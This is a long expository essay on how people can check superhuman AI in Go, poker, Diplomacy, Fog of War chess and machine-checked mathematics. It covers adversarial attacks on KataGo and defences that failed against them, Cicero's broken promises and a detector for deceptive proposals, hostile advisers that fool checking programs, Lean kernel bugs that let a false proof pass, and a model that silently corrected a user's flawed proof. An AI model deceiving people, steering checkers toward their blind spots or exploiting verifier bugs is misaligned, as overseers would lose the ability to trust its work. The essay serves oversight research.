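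Shin Jin-seo's three-game match against KataGo in July 2026 gave mixed evidence. He had a two-stone handicap, meaning he started each game with two stones already on the board. He had five hours per game, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move and could not calculate during his turns. These terms were meant to give the two sides roughly equal chances, according to Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026). In the first game, KataGo's third move surprised him. He said afterwards that all his preparation had become useless within two moves, and that he had even wanted to ask for a restart. He made no clear mistake in the opening, but his lead shrank, and a slight error on move 90 lost him the game.

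He won the other two games, the last by 11.5 points. Seoul Shinmun's *AI 바둑神 꺾은 ‘인간승리’…신진서, 카타고 상대 극적인 역전승* (2026) credits a strategy of taking territory and avoiding fights. He had to protect his advantage against KataGo for more than 200 moves, which nobody can do from memory. But no leading player from before 2016 faced KataGo on the same terms, so the result does not show how much of this skill he owes to AI.

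An experimenter could test understanding more directly by choosing an opening that professionals have learned from KataGo and having the opponent play a slightly bad move that nobody studies. Players who know why the usual moves work should punish the mistake more often than equally strong players who have never studied that opening. An overseer is in a similar position whenever a system gives advice about a new situation.

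### A ring of stones

Professionals had studied with KataGo for years when researchers discovered that it made a mistake even amateurs can learn to avoid. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) looked for such mistakes by training a second program to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. The attacker played many games, starting against early, weaker versions of KataGo. It used KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's moves, rather than assuming the best reply as an ordinary engine does, so it could aim for positions where KataGo would make mistakes.

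The first attacker won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. Wang and colleagues blocked this with a rule about when KataGo may pass, and the attacker then lost all 1,000 test games. So they trained a second attacker, which exploited a much more serious weakness.

In Go, a player captures a connected group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. The second attacker lets KataGo build a group that closes into a ring around some of the attacker's stones, while surrounding the ring from outside. A person can see that the ring is running out of empty points, but KataGo defends it too late and loses the whole group. For most of such a game, KataGo estimates its chance of winning at above 99%, and the estimate often collapses only one move before the capture, so an overseer who relied on it would have had no useful warning.

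KataGo's search is measured in visits, roughly the number of positions it examines before a move. At 4,096 visits it is much stronger than the best human players, yet it lost 97.3% of 1,000 games to this attacker. Even at ten million visits, which take over an hour per move on a good home computer, it lost 72% of 50 games. The attacker used only 600 visits per move. It plays Go badly and loses to human amateurs. A single rating scale cannot represent these results, because it would have to place the attacker both above KataGo and below the amateurs.

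One member of the research team, the Go expert Kellin Pelrine, learned the trick by studying the attacker's games. Playing without computer help, Pelrine won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. Pelrine also won after giving the bot nine handicap stones, an advantage that would let a professional beat practically any opponent. Other players have since used the trick against several other leading Go programs.

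Pelrine showed that KataGo was wrong without matching its overall strength at Go. The researchers needed a copy of the program to experiment on, a great deal of computing power and an outcome that nobody could dispute, in this case a captured group. Another Go program's evaluation would have been a poor substitute for that outcome, because many of them have the same weakness. The attacking program won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, although it had never trained on either. Pelrine, who understood why the attack worked, beat Leela Zero even when it used 100,000 visits per move.

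### Attempts at a defence

In December 2022 KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its training games from positions where the ring attack was under way. By May 2023 the newest network, using only 32 visits per move, won all 50 test games against the original attacker. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against the improved networks, increasing its total training by about half, and it won 47% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits per move.

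Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of this defence and two others. In one, they trained KataGo and the attacker in turn for nine rounds, so that KataGo met a new version of the attack each time. In the other, they built a Go program on a vision transformer, a different type of neural network from the one KataGo used. They wanted to know whether the old type was to blame, since it might judge a group by looking at one small part of it at a time. New attackers beat all three:

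| Defence | New attack | KataGo's or new program's visits per move | Games won by attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on ring positions, to December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Training on ring positions, to December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% |
| Training on ring positions, to May 2024 | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds against attackers | Ring, last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
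| Nine rounds against attackers | Ring, separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds against attackers | Ring, separately trained attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

In the "gift" attack, which does not involve a ring, KataGo gives away two stones for no benefit. A rule against repeating an earlier position then stops it from recapturing, which brings one of the attacker's dead groups back to life. KataGo had trained under this rule, and its network receives a list of the moves the rule forbids.

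Each kind of training worked well against attacks the program had already faced. After nine rounds, KataGo lost only a low single-digit percentage of games to the earlier attackers. The later attackers made rings of a different size or put different stones inside them. People barely notice these differences and find every version about equally easy to defend against. KataGo had apparently learned to recognise particular rings without learning the general principle. TuesdayBornWhale makes much the same complaint about professionals and their openings.

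The defences did increase the computing power needed for attacks. The separately trained attacker in the table won 81% of games at 512 visits but almost none at 4,096. Tseng and colleagues also found that defending against any one fixed attack takes little computing power, and think training against a large enough variety of attacks might eventually work. The obstacle is the computing power needed to find those attacks. In the nine-round experiment, training the attackers took 18 times as much as training KataGo to resist them. As of December 2026, nobody seems to have published a Go program that withstands newly trained attackers.

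A fixed set of known failures is a poor test of a repaired system. The May 2023 network would have passed a test made up of the original attacker's games, but a retrained attacker still beat it nearly half the time. To find out whether a repair has worked, an overseer has to search for new failures after making it.

### Do such positions matter?

Rings of this kind are rare between players who are both trying to play well, so the weakness that the attackers found matters little for some uses. It barely affects a professional who reviews ordinary games with KataGo, and it can hardly have affected the scores that Shin and colleagues calculated from professional games.

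Ordinary review is also unlikely to find such errors because they are so rare. Suppose a program makes a gross error in one game out of 10,000. An expert who reviews 1,000 randomly chosen games has about a 10% chance of seeing one. To have a 95% chance, the expert would need to review about 30,000 games, which would take eight years at ten a day. KataGo had been public since 2019, and many professionals and enthusiasts used it, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited either weakness before they did.

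The objection fails when somebody wants the program to go wrong. The attacker could only place stones or pass, like any other player, yet it brought about the rare position in nearly every game. The same could happen if an overseer used a strong program to check another system's advice. Without being better than the checking program overall, a hostile adviser could steer the game towards positions that the program misjudges, and the program would then approve the bad advice with high confidence.

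An attacker that can train against an exact copy of a program has a large advantage, and the developers of a closed system can refuse to give one out. But an overseer can have the same advantage, at least if they work for the developer. Training the ring attacker took about 14% as much computing power as training KataGo, and the same share would be a great deal for one of today's largest AI systems. The attacker that exploited early passing took only 0.13%. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable, so finding comparable errors in other superhuman systems could take much more computing power.

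## Poker, Diplomacy and Fog of War chess

In chess and Go, both players see the whole position, so an experimenter can usually identify a best move and judge advice against it. This is much harder in games where players hide cards, plans or pieces from each other. The best play may be to choose at random between several actions, since a predictable player is easy to exploit. Luck decides many individual results. Lying can also be part of good play, as it was for the hidden killer in the Mafia oversight game, so a false statement does not by itself show that a system has gone wrong.

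### One bluff in three

Suppose two poker players have $100 in the pot and no more cards to come. The first player can bet another $100 or give up the pot. If the first player bets, the second can fold or call by matching the bet. The first player's hand is certain either to win or to lose if called. According to the poker magazine Card Player, the first player should then make two-thirds of bets with strong hands and one-third as bluffs.

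The second player's choice explains the ratio. Calling wins $200 against a bluff (the pot and the bet) and loses $100 against a strong hand. If *b* is the share of bets that are bluffs, the average result of calling is

200*b* − 100(1 − *b*) = 300*b* − 100

This is zero at *b* = 1/3, the same as the result of folding. With fewer bluffs the second player should always fold, and with more they should always call.

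In another Card Player example, a player reaches the last card with 100 hands, bets 40 strong ones and should bluff with 20 of the other 60. The table shows this player's average winnings per hand with a $100 pot:

| Weak hands bluffed, out of 60 | Opponent always folds | Opponent always calls | Guaranteed winnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $40 | $80 | $40 |
| 20 | $60 | $60 | $60 |
| All 60 | $100 | $20 | $20 |

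An overseer who sees one bluff fail cannot tell whether it was a mistake, because a player who bluffs correctly and one who bluffs far too often would both sometimes make the same bluff. The overseer has to judge the player's policy, which is the probability of each action in each situation. To distinguish a player who bluffs in a third of their bets from one who bluffs in half, at two standard errors, the overseer needs to see the cards behind about 36 bets. If opponents call half the time and the other hands stay hidden, the player has to make about 72 bets, all in comparable situations.

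### Exploitability as ground truth

A policy's exploitability is how much worse it does than perfect play when the opponent knows the policy and responds as well as possible. In the table, perfect play guarantees $60 a hand, so never bluffing has an exploitability of $20 and always bluffing has an exploitability of $40. A policy with zero exploitability is an equilibrium strategy. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, such a policy cannot lose on average if the players take turns in each seat.

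Exploitability therefore gives an overseer a correct standard for judging a whole policy, even if no human plays that well. But it measures only the worst case. Against an opponent who never folds, the player in the table would earn more by never bluffing than by following the balanced policy.

Computing exploitability means finding the best reply to a policy throughout the game. Researchers have done this for limit hold'em, a form of poker with fixed bet sizes and about 10¹⁴ decision points. No-limit hold'em, where players can bet any amount they have, can have more than 10¹⁶⁰. Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, therefore settled for a lower bound on exploitability. Their program looks up a bot's policy to work out how likely the bot is to hold each possible hand, then picks the action that would earn most if nobody bet again.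 The program's winnings are a lower bound because a perfect opponent would win at least as much.

The three best bots in a 2016 competition finished within 0.024 big blinds per hand of each other (a big blind is a compulsory opening bet). Lisý and Bowling tested two of them, along with older bots, and found that they could lose several big blinds per hand, while a player who folds every hand loses only 0.75. The competition results had not revealed this weakness, just as KataGo's results against professionals did not reveal that it would lose to the ring attack.

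Exploitability is less useful with more than two players. Brown and Sandholm (2019) explain that an equilibrium is then hard even to approximate, and that playing one may not help. In their example, everyone picks a point on a ring and wants to be as far as possible from the others. Any even spacing is an equilibrium, but there are infinitely many, and players who each choose a different one may end up close together. An equilibrium also protects only against one player changing strategy, so a player can lose when several opponents change theirs at once.

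### Libratus and Pluribus

The two best-known poker programs came from Carnegie Mellon University. Brown and Sandholm's *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker* reports that one of them, Libratus, defeated four leading specialists in two-player no-limit hold'em over 120,000 hands in January 2017. It won by an average of 0.147 big blinds per hand.

Pluribus followed in 2019 and beat elite professionals at tables of six. It played 10,000 hands over twelve days against five professionals at a time. After Brown and Sandholm used a statistical method to remove much of the luck, its average win was 0.048 big blinds per hand, with a standard error of 0.025. That margin is just under two standard errors, and reducing the standard error to 0.005 would have taken about 250,000 hands.

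Before acting, Pluribus calculates what it would do with every hand it could be holding, so that its bets reveal little about its actual hand. An overseer with a record of these calculations could directly check what proportion of its bets are bluffs, instead of waiting for opponents to call.

### How much of Cicero's success was negotiation?

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players control European powers and compete for 34 supply centres. A player wins by holding 18 of them. Players negotiate in private, then reveal their moves simultaneously. They can support each other's attacks, but no promise is binding.

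Meta's Cicero combines a planning program with a language model trained on messages from about 40,000 online games of Diplomacy. The planner predicts everyone's moves and chooses Cicero's own, and the language model writes messages that fit the plan. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) reports the results of 40 games that Cicero played anonymously in an online league. Its average score was 25.8%, compared with 12.4% for its 82 opponents. It ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game, and second among the 19 who played at least five.

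In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) ran another 24 games, with two to four people in each and copies of Cicero in the other seats. Cicero won 20. It filled 99 of the 168 seats, so if all players had been equally good, it would have won about 14 games, and the chance of it winning 20 or more would have been about 1%. Its advantage depended heavily on the country it played. As Austria it averaged 7.9 centres at the end of the game to the humans' 1.0, but as Italy it averaged 4.1 to their 3.9.

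Wongkamjan and colleagues tested how much negotiation helps Cicero by having copies of it play each other 180 times. In each game, three copies could send messages and four could not. Depending on the game, the three sent normal messages, only messages about moves, or random messages from old games. The better of the first two kinds added an estimated 0.2 supply centres compared with random messages (95% interval −0.5 to 0.9), while playing France instead of Russia added 2.8. Cicero's tactics therefore seem to explain most of its success, although messages might matter more when the other players are human.

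The researchers also tested persuasion in the games with people. Players entered their intended moves before negotiating, and the researchers counted a suggestion as persuasive if the recipient made a suggested move that they had not planned. People succeeded in 21.1% of their attempts to persuade other people, and Cicero succeeded in 10.9% of its attempts to persuade people. *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (2025) gives an example in which Turkey apologises for a past betrayal and proposes attacks on Moscow and Warsaw, which Russia then orders. Without a record of Russia's earlier plans, it would be impossible to tell whether Russia had intended to attack anyway.

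No published result seems to show that any system is superhuman at Diplomacy as a whole. Cicero's tactics are probably superhuman, at least in fast games, but it negotiates less well than good human players. Bakhtin and colleagues found that a method that produced superhuman play in two-player Diplomacy did badly in games with several humans, because the program had learned to play in ways that human allies did not expect.

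### Did Cicero deceive people?

Bakhtin and colleagues describe Cicero as "largely honest and helpful" to the players it negotiated with. Critics, including Peter Park and colleagues in a 2024 survey of AI deception, argue that it deceived people. The disagreement is partly about what counts as deception.

Cicero's language model writes each message to match the moves the planner has chosen at that moment. But the planner recalculates after every message, and Cicero does not have to tell a player when it drops a plan it promised to follow. A promise can therefore match Cicero's plan when sent and still be false by the end of the turn. Cicero also has a filter that blocks messages likely to harm its prospects, such as one that reveals an attack to the victim. The design mostly avoids deception if the term covers only statements that contradict one's current plan, but allows it if the term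 includes letting someone rely on a promise that no longer holds.

The language model also makes mistakes. Experts judged that 93% of its unfiltered messages fitted the plan. In a separate test, a filter caught 65% of the messages that contradicted the plan.

In the 24 later games, Wongkamjan and colleagues used a program to compare promises with final orders. It flagged a broken promise in 0.76% of Cicero's messages to people and 1.5% of people's messages to each other. Only about half of the program's flags were correct, so the comparison is rough. The program also cannot tell a lie from a later change of plan. An experimenter could do this for Cicero by comparing each message with the plan recorded when it was sent, but there is no such record for human players.

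People were poor at detecting lies. They marked 14.4% of Cicero's messages as lies, twice the rate for messages from other people. Among 2,276 messages between people, the senders admitted that 45 were lies. Recipients suspected 162 messages, of which five were admitted lies. Choosing 162 messages at random would have found about three.

### Detecting a deceptive proposal

Wongkamjan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Should I Trust You?*, built a detector that considers what each player stands to gain from a proposal. It uses the part of Cicero that estimates a player's future results, and calculates three quantities:

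- **Bait:** how much the recipient would gain by following the proposal if the sender kept the promise.
- **Switch:** how much the recipient would lose, after following it, if the sender broke the promise instead of keeping it.
- **Edge:** how much a sender who planned to break the promise would gain if the recipient followed the proposal.

Suppose, in an invented example, that Austria asks Italy for support. Italy expects a score of 20% if it refuses, 26% if it agrees and Austria keeps its word, and 12% if it agrees and Austria attacks. Austria expects 15% from attacking without Italy's support and 24% from attacking with it. The bait is the 6 points Italy gains by agreeing if Austria keeps its word, the switch is the 14 points Italy loses if Austria attacks instead, and the edge is the 9 points Italy's support adds to Austria's attack. Large values for all three suggest that the offer is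 too good to be true. A small neural network uses these values and the text of the message to predict whether it should be flagged.

On 1,000 messages from games between people, including 80 that the senders had marked as lies, the detector flagged 20 messages, 19 of which were lies. Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model, was given the board position and Cicero's predicted moves. It flagged 456 messages, 44 of which were lies. Picking 456 messages at random would have caught about 36. This is weak evidence about how well a current language model would do, because Llama 3.1 8B is far behind the models of late 2026.

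The researchers wanted to catch as many lies as possible, but their detector missed 61 of the 80. Of those 61, 41 contained no proposal that it could translate into moves. Without one, it cannot evaluate a false excuse or a false declaration of friendship. In a larger collection of games that included Cicero, it flagged 1.4% of messages, and human reviewers confirmed 73% of the flags they checked. Its warnings are therefore worth taking seriously, but an unflagged proposal may still be deceptive.

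### Cicero as an adviser

In *Personalized Help for Optimizing Low-Skilled Users' Strategy* (2024), Gu, Wongkamjan and colleagues turned Cicero into an adviser called Pholus. They ran twelve games with 41 players, some of whom had never played Diplomacy. Each turn, they randomly assigned each player to receive no advice, suggested messages, suggested moves, or both. Pholus updated its suggestions whenever a player sent a message.

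| Players | Suggested moves accepted | Suggested messages accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Beginners | 32.6% of 872 | 6.3% of 1,413 |
| Experienced | 6.4% of 2,807 | 3.4% of 2,912 |

These figures understate the influence of the advice because players often adapted it. For example, when Pholus suggested the message "bounce in Galicia again?", one player sent a longer version of the same question.

Gu and colleagues used a regression to estimate how the advice affected the number of centres gained each turn, allowing for the player's country and experience. Receiving both kinds of advice had the largest positive association with gains, and suggested moves alone had a slight one. Receiving no advice was associated with about 0.05 fewer centres per turn, and suggested messages alone were also associated with fewer. In the five games where beginners received both kinds of advice, one was eliminated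 and the other four finished with more centres than they had started with.

The random assignment makes the comparison fairer, but because it changes every turn, the estimates may miss some of the benefit of advice. A good move on one turn can lead to a gain several turns later, when the player may be receiving no advice.

The study also doesn't show whether players could tell good suggestions from bad ones. Pholus was never hostile, and nobody marked each suggestion as right or wrong. Experienced players rejected 94% of suggested moves, perhaps because they trusted themselves too much or because they knew something Pholus hadn't taken into account. Some complained that it ignored their alliances, and it sometimes proposed attacking a country the player wanted as an ally. Such an attack might be tactically right but still bad advice, because the player could lose an ally for the rest of the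 game.

### How Obscuro plays Fog of War chess

In Fog of War chess, players see their own pieces and the squares those pieces can move to, but little else. There is no check or checkmate. A player wins by capturing the king, sometimes with a piece that the opponent never saw coming. Zhang and Sandholm (2026), in *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games*, describe Obscuro, the first superhuman program for this game. It chooses a move as follows:

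1. It lists every position that fits what it has seen. On average there are about 17,000.
2. It samples a few hundred of these and builds a tree of possible continuations, keeping track of what each player would know.
3. It calculates an approximate equilibrium for the tree, using Stockfish 14 to evaluate the positions at the ends of the branches.
4. It extends the tree where the calculation suggests that more depth would help, and repeats the calculation until its time runs out.
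5. It picks a move at random from at most three candidates, using the probabilities it has calculated.

The main difficulty is that each player's best move depends on what the opponent believes, which depends on what the opponent thinks the player believes, and so on. Following this reasoning all the way can involve 10¹⁸ positions. Obscuro drops a position from its search tree if it can deduce that the opponent knows Obscuro has ruled it out. This shortcut could discard something important, but it works well in practice.

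Obscuro scored 85.1% in 1,000 games against the previous best program. It won 97 of 100 completed games against people with ratings between 1450 and 2006. Running on an ordinary desktop computer with a six-core processor, it then beat the top-ranked player on Chess.com by 16 games to 4. The match took place over two days, so the player could study the first ten games overnight. With only 20 games, the 95% confidence interval for Obscuro's true score is wide, from 56% to 94%, but even the lower end would make it the stronger player.

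### Blunders that may be correct

Fog of War chess lets an experimenter study hidden information in a game that has a real skill gap between machines and people, and whose rules are mostly familiar to chess players. It has two players with opposite interests, so exploitability is a meaningful standard, as it is in two-player poker. Unlike poker, it has no dealt cards, so all the uncertainty comes from the players' choices.

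In one game that Obscuro played against itself, White opened with the c-pawn (1.c4) and Black replied with the d-pawn (1...d5). White's queen then moved to a4, attacking Black's king along a diagonal. Black could not see the queen, pushed the d-pawn again and lost the king on the next move. Ignoring such a threat would be an absurd mistake in ordinary chess. Ten of 10,000 self-play games ended within six moves a side, all because a player had left a similar diagonal open. Zhang and Sandholm think most or all of these very short games are probably part of optimal play. If Black always guarded the diagonal, White could exploit that predictability.

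Another game contains a position where White can give up a rook to draw out Black's king, then choose between two bishop moves with equal probability. Which one captures the king depends on where the king goes next. The plan wins at once half the time and otherwise leaves White well behind. It is probably the best choice against a perfect opponent, but a safer plan may be better against a weak one. An overseer who graded only the bishop move would rate the same policy very high or very low depending on whether that move happened to capture the king.

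Looking at the full board afterwards can therefore mislead an overseer. Suppose that a player's information fits 20 equally likely positions. A capture wins a pawn in 16 of them and loses the queen, worth nine pawns, in the other four. The average result is

(16 × 1 − 4 × 9) / 20 = −1

The capture succeeds 80% of the time but loses a pawn's worth of value on average. An experimenter who graded it by running Stockfish on the true position would usually call it a good move. A fair grade would compare the move with what Obscuro calculates from the information the player could see, though this is a less precise standard than Stockfish provides in ordinary chess. Zhang and Sandholm estimate that Obscuro's strategy is typically about half a pawn from equilibrium, even within the game tree it has built.

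A hostile adviser in Fog of War chess could excuse almost any disaster as a reasonable risk that went wrong. Suppose an honest adviser recommends leaving the king exposed in 1% of comparable situations and a hostile one in 5%. A player who knew the honest rate would need to see about 120 such situations to detect the difference at two standard errors. Obscuro's games against itself last about 58 moves a side, and only a few of those moves involve the same kind of risk, so the player would probably lose several games before having enough evidence to accuse the adviser.

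## Machine-checked mathematics and protein structure

In Fog of War chess, an overseer can rarely be certain whether a single move was good. In mathematics, by contrast, a program can check every step of a fully written-out proof, so the author's honesty doesn't matter. Protein structure is in between, because a laboratory can usually find out whether a prediction was right, but this may take months or years, and laboratories make mistakes too. AI systems have gone beyond the best human work in both fields, and each kind of check leaves some questions for people to answer.

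### How a small program checks a long proof

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the rules of logic. This check takes far too many steps to do by hand. In Lean, a small program called the kernel does it, and every proof has to pass.

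The kernel applies a fixed set of rules. One of them allows anyone who has proved *P*, and that *P* implies *Q*, to conclude *Q*. To check such a step, the kernel only has to confirm that *P* is the same statement in both places. The check doesn't depend on why the author thought of *P* or whether the theorem is interesting. Unlike the variations in Willis's chess debates, a formal proof also has to cover every case. A reader who trusts the kernel can therefore accept a proof millions of lines long from an author they don't trust.

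Writing formal proofs used to be very slow. According to Hales, people needed about 20 work-years to formalise the proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack spheres. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that its AI had formalised a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, using 13 million lines of Lean. Checking a formal proof takes fewer resources than writing one, but it can still require a powerful computer. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, reports that Anthropic asked the blog's author to look at the Fermat proof. The author's computer ran out of memory, and the check needed a borrowed machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

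### When the checker is wrong

The kernel is software and can have bugs. On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted disproof of the Collatz conjecture, which Lean accepted although it was invalid. (The conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve even numbers and replace each odd number *N* with 3*N* + 1.) *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) explains that the disproof exploited a missing check in the kernel. Lean's developers had a fix ready within an hour of the bug report.

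People who worry about the kernel can have a second, independently written program check the same proof. Another checker, nanoda, also accepted the disproof, because of a different bug. In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026) wrote that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that a kernel had missed. De Moura responded to the same facts more hopefully, noting that the false proof needed two unrelated bugs and passed only an outdated version of nanoda, whose developers had already fixed their bug. Both are right, but an author who can study both checkers can look for a false proof that both accept. Kumar could not rule out that the AI had seen the report of nanoda's bug.

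So far, that danger seems mostly theoretical. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) reports that he had not seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless someone had explicitly asked it to. Breitner nevertheless supervised Claude in writing the checker con-leche and a proof that it can never accept a false theorem. In *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, de Moura (2026) notes that the proof assumes set theory is consistent, and that compiler bugs could still cause errors. To reduce that risk, Breitner produced a second version in another programming language.

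### A correct proof of the wrong statement

A perfect kernel would still check only the statement it received. Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is 3 or more. Xena gives a Lean version that looks right at first glance:

for all natural numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n*, if *n* ≥ 3 then *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* ≠ *cⁿ*

In Lean, however, the natural numbers include 0. If *a*, *b* and *c* are all 0 and *n* is 3, the equation becomes 0 + 0 = 0, so the statement is false. An AI asked to prove or disprove this version could return a correct, machine-checked disproof. Anyone who read only the label "Fermat's Last Theorem" would conclude that the theorem was false.

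Most mathematicians would be suspicious of that result, but less suspicious of a mistake that made the statement easier to prove. Suppose someone corrects the first error by requiring *a*, *b* and *c* to be positive, but carelessly adds the condition *a* + *b* + *c* < 3. No three positive whole numbers satisfy it, so the statement is trivially true because it applies to nothing. Lean would accept a very short proof, and the result would be what everyone expected.

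A Lean expert could find either mistake in seconds, but other statements depend on thousands of lines of definitions. One formal version of the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry, needs more than 10,000 lines beyond Lean's standard library. The company Axiom announced a machine-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem about the building blocks of symmetry. Its statement relies on about 5,600 lines of definitions from an AI-generated library, and the Xena post reports that its writer had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them carefully. The post calls the existence of the proof by far the strongest evidence that the definitions are right. This is reasonable for errors that would make the theorem false, because Axiom's system could not then have proved it, but the proof does not rule out errors that make the theorem easier to prove.

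Sometimes the formal proof proves a different result from the paper's. In October 2026 OpenAI released hundreds of AI-written mathematics papers, many with Lean code. For about 38 of the 290 theorems with code, the code did not state the paper's main result. OpenAI had never claimed that it did, but readers who saw a paper next to a successful Lean check could easily assume so.

A program called Comparator prevents the author of a solution from changing the statement to be proved without anyone noticing. In *Machine-Checked Mathematics in the Age of AI*, de Moura gives an example in which a challenge file asks for a number and a proof that it is greater than 37, and the solution supplies 38 with a proof. The AI supplies only the missing parts, while the person who sets the challenge writes the statement and still has to get it right.

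### The Navier–Stokes proofs

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For about 90 years, nobody knew whether they allow a smooth flow to reach unlimited speed in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that this can happen when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. About 10,000 AI agents, running an unreleased model, found the proof in 88 hours. GPT-6 Astra, a weaker model, then took 17 hours to write the proof in Lean and verify it. In November Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, and the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster published an AI-assisted proof that needs no outside force.

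These systems did something no person had done, but that does not by itself mean an overseer cannot check their work. A mathematician who could never have found a proof may be able to follow it, given enough time. For oversight, the difficulty of reading the AI's proofs therefore matters more than how much better it is than people at finding them.

The Lean check does not make the written proof any more reliable. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) compares parts of OpenAI's paper with its Lean code and finds different arguments. In one step, OpenAI's paper bounds a function using four extra derivatives, while the Lean version needs five. In another, the Lean code proves a different bound by a different method. Lean certifies the theorem because the code contains a complete argument of its own. OpenAI's paper could still contain mistakes, though Bastounis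 and colleagues do not claim that it does.

They show how this can happen with an example from school algebra. The task is to prove that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* ≥ −1. A user gave GPT-6 Astra a wrong proof, which factorised the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)² instead of (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), and asked for the same argument in Lean. Astra corrected the mistake without saying so and returned a valid Lean proof, but the user's proof was still wrong. An experimenter who used Lean to grade written explanations could therefore give full marks to false reasons, as the training of the chess model C1 did when it rewarded only the move.

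Astra also agreed with Bastounis and colleagues about both discrepancies in the Navier–Stokes proof. Since a stronger model had found the proof, this is a small example of a weaker model checking a stronger one's work. But the researchers told Astra they were concerned about the passage and asked it to point out mistranslations. They would have had to ask the same question about faithfully translated passages to learn how often it raises false alarms.

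### Seventeen million lines and no paper

On 20 November 2026 Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 that is closely connected to how prime numbers are distributed. Claude had found the proof, and Alpöge published it as 17 million lines of Lean without a written version. One day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) expressed full confidence in it. (Mathlib is Lean's standard library, which human experts review.) Their confidence rested on four questions:

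| Question | How they answered it |
|---|---|
| Does the Lean statement mean what it should? | Experts in Lean and number theory had already vetted it for Mathlib |
| Does the code compile? | Dozens of people compiled it without errors |
| Does the code prove that exact statement? | Two independent programs compared the statements |
| Is the proof valid? | Lean's kernel and several other checkers accepted it |

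Only the first question needed mathematical judgement, and people had answered it before they knew the proof existed. The rest mostly took computing time. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that nanoda checked the complete exported proof in less than 28 minutes. Lean's list of the proof's axioms, the assumptions it uses without proving them, contained only the three standard ones.

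Sutherland ran the checks with Claude Code, and Claude had written one of the checkers, con-leche. If these had been the only checks, Claude would largely have been checking itself. The result is convincing because many people repeated the work, and because nanoda and Lean's official kernel did not depend on Claude's honesty.

Mathematicians know that the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis is true, but they don't yet understand why. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein 2026) links to a 265-page draft that tries to explain the proof in ordinary mathematical terms. The draft reduces the hypothesis to thirteen other statements and proves none of them outright. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, the mathematician Terence Tao (2026) ranked that week's results by how well people had "digested"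 them and put this proof last. In September, Tao (2026) had warned that an AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem might spoil it as a source of further advances.

*After Math* (De Toffoli and Duede, 2026) asks whether mathematics is about to be "solved", as many people say chess and Go have been. The comparison is loose, because a valid proof settles its question, while an engine's score is only an estimate except in endgames covered by tablebases. But the Riemann proof leaves mathematicians in much the same position as a grandmaster who has seen Stockfish's move and does not understand it.

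### What a theorem means for a standard in use

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, reporting results that an internal Claude model had found. A lattice is a regular grid of points, usually in hundreds of dimensions. New encryption standards meant to withstand quantum computers rely on the difficulty of certain problems about such grids. One paper describes a new attack, and the other three support the security of some lattice systems. Lean had checked the proofs, according to The Record's *AI "encryption-breaking" discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (2026).

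The attack is a "quasi-polynomial" quantum algorithm for certain lattice problems. This describes how fast the running time grows as the problem gets bigger, and it covers an enormous range. Suppose that an algorithm needs

2^((log₂ *n*)^*k*)

steps for a problem of size *n*. At *n* = 1,024, log₂ *n* is 10. If *k* = 2, the algorithm needs 2¹⁰⁰ steps, and if *k* = 3, it needs 2¹⁰⁰⁰, hardly fewer than the 2¹⁰²⁴ steps of a simple exponential method. These numbers are invented, but they show why a correct theorem about growth does not tell a bank whether its keys are safe. Someone also has to work out the cost at the key sizes in use, and whether the problem in the theorem is the one that protects the keys.

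The Cryptography Incident Review Group (2026), a panel of cryptographers, found in *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* that the attack does not break ML-KEM or ML-DSA, the main US standards. The panel expected the attack to improve and advised organisations to continue moving to the new standards. On 3 December the US standards agency said it remained confident in them.

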